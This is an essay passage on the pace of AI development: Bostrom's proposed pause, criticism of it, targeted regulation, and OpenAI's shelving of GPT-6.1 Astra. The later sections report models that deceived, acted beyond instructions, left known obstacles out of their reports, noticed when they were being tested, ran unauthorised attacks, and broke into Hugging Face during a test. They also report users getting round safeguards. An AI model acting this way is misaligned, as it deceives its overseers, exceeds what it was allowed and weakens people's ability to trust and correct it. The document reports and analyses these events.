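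Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system is built, when researchers can study it directly, so he suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before wide use. He would end the pause early if the system kept passing safety tests and extend it if the system kept failing. A badly run pause could backfire by moving the work into secret or military projects, or by burdening useful applications with rules that don't reduce the real dangers. He prefers that a leading developer give up some of its lead, though he thinks any lead is now only a few months.

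The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. One weakness of the surgery analogy is that a patient consents to an operation and risks only their own life, whereas launching superintelligence would also risk the lives of people who had refused. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, since the old and sick gain most from speed and the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people, but thinks it could be one part of a wider view.

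The argument also has little bearing on ordinary AI tools. A better mammogram reader won't give anyone 1,400 years of life, so the case for tolerating high risk doesn't apply to it.

### Slowing only what is dangerous

Some measures slow nearly all AI. Bostrom mentions taxes on data centres and limits on chip exports, which would make computing more expensive for cancer research and cyberattacks alike. Other measures apply only to particular systems or uses. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a structured safety argument before continuing to train their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Such a rule would not affect a company that makes software for reading mammograms.

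Many of the tools with the best evidence can therefore go ahead separately from the most advanced models. Breast screening software, flood forecasts and systems that let power lines carry more electricity are specialised, and none of them can plan a cyberattack. Governments could pay for trials of these tools, open up the data they need and speed up their approval without making those models any more capable. Specialised tools can still be dangerous, since a model that designs helpful proteins might also help someone design a toxin.

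The benefits of a general model are much harder to separate from its dangers. OpenAI considers GPT-6.2 Astra more useful to scientists than any other model (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026), but also puts it in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, or offer some abilities only to laboratories it has checked. But these measures can fail, and OpenAI had to adjust what the model refuses after finding that users could get round its safeguards more easily than before. Sales to scientists also help pay for the next, more powerful model.

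In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That limit is hard to set. A strict one might allow smaller medical gains but rule out the largest, because Amodei's forecast of a century of biological progress in a decade depends on AI that surpasses the best scientists.

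### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a real case of delay. The company planned to release it in October 2026, after launching GPT-6 Astra in early September. People expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This persistence was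 largely the source of both the improvement and the danger.

The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, just before its annual event for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). But the delay was short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), between 17 and 47 days after the shelved model would have appeared. OpenAI reported that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

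If a serious accident would have taken GPT-6.1 Astra off the market for a year, the delay was worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of an accident by more than about 5 to 13 percentage points. The real threshold was lower, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra during the delay and because an accident could also have harmed other people. Given how serious the reported failings were, the delay seems worthwhile.

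It is less clear how much safer the eventual release was. Mowshowitz reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. The delay may have kept a worse model from the public, but it didn't produce one clearly better behaved than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. On the day OpenAI announced its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

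Jackson thinks the decision was right but that a private company shouldn't make it, because rivals gain by releasing their own models while a careful company waits. A regulator could hold all companies to the same standard, though it would also face the incentive that slowed the FDA. Delaying a release also leaves some dangers in place, since the company can keep using the model internally. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved.
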